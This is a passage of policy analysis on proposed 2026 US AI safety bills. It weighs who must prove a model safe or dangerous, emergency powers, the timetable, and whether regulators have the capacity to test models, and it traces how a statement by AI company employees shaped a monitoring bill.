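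Its sponsors describe the duty in different ways in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. This puts the duty on the developer, but it sounds closer to the reasonable care of the final SB 1047 than to a duty to show safety. Sara Jacobs spoke of emergency authority over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", and the government would have to establish that danger first.

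This difference matters because of the bill's timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have to spot a dangerous model to stop it.

A law could also require evaluations that the regulator had no capacity to carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, made this point about a proposal for compulsory federal assessment before release. It argued that the requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that the government could keep up with new models. It added that, with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. A slow regulator delays safe and dangerous models alike if they need its approval, and companies will press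 it to hurry. If no approval is needed, companies can release both kinds before the regulator has assessed them.

There is little evidence that the scientists' demand shaped these federal bills. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff cites warnings from "AI experts and industry executives" without naming a paper or statement, and singles out independent monitors inside companies as promising. By contrast, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a 2026 bill, as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. That statement asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, rather than asking developers to prove their models safe. The MONITOR Act resembles what Bengio and colleagues proposed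 in *Science*, but legislators could have arrived at the same design by using drug approval as their model.
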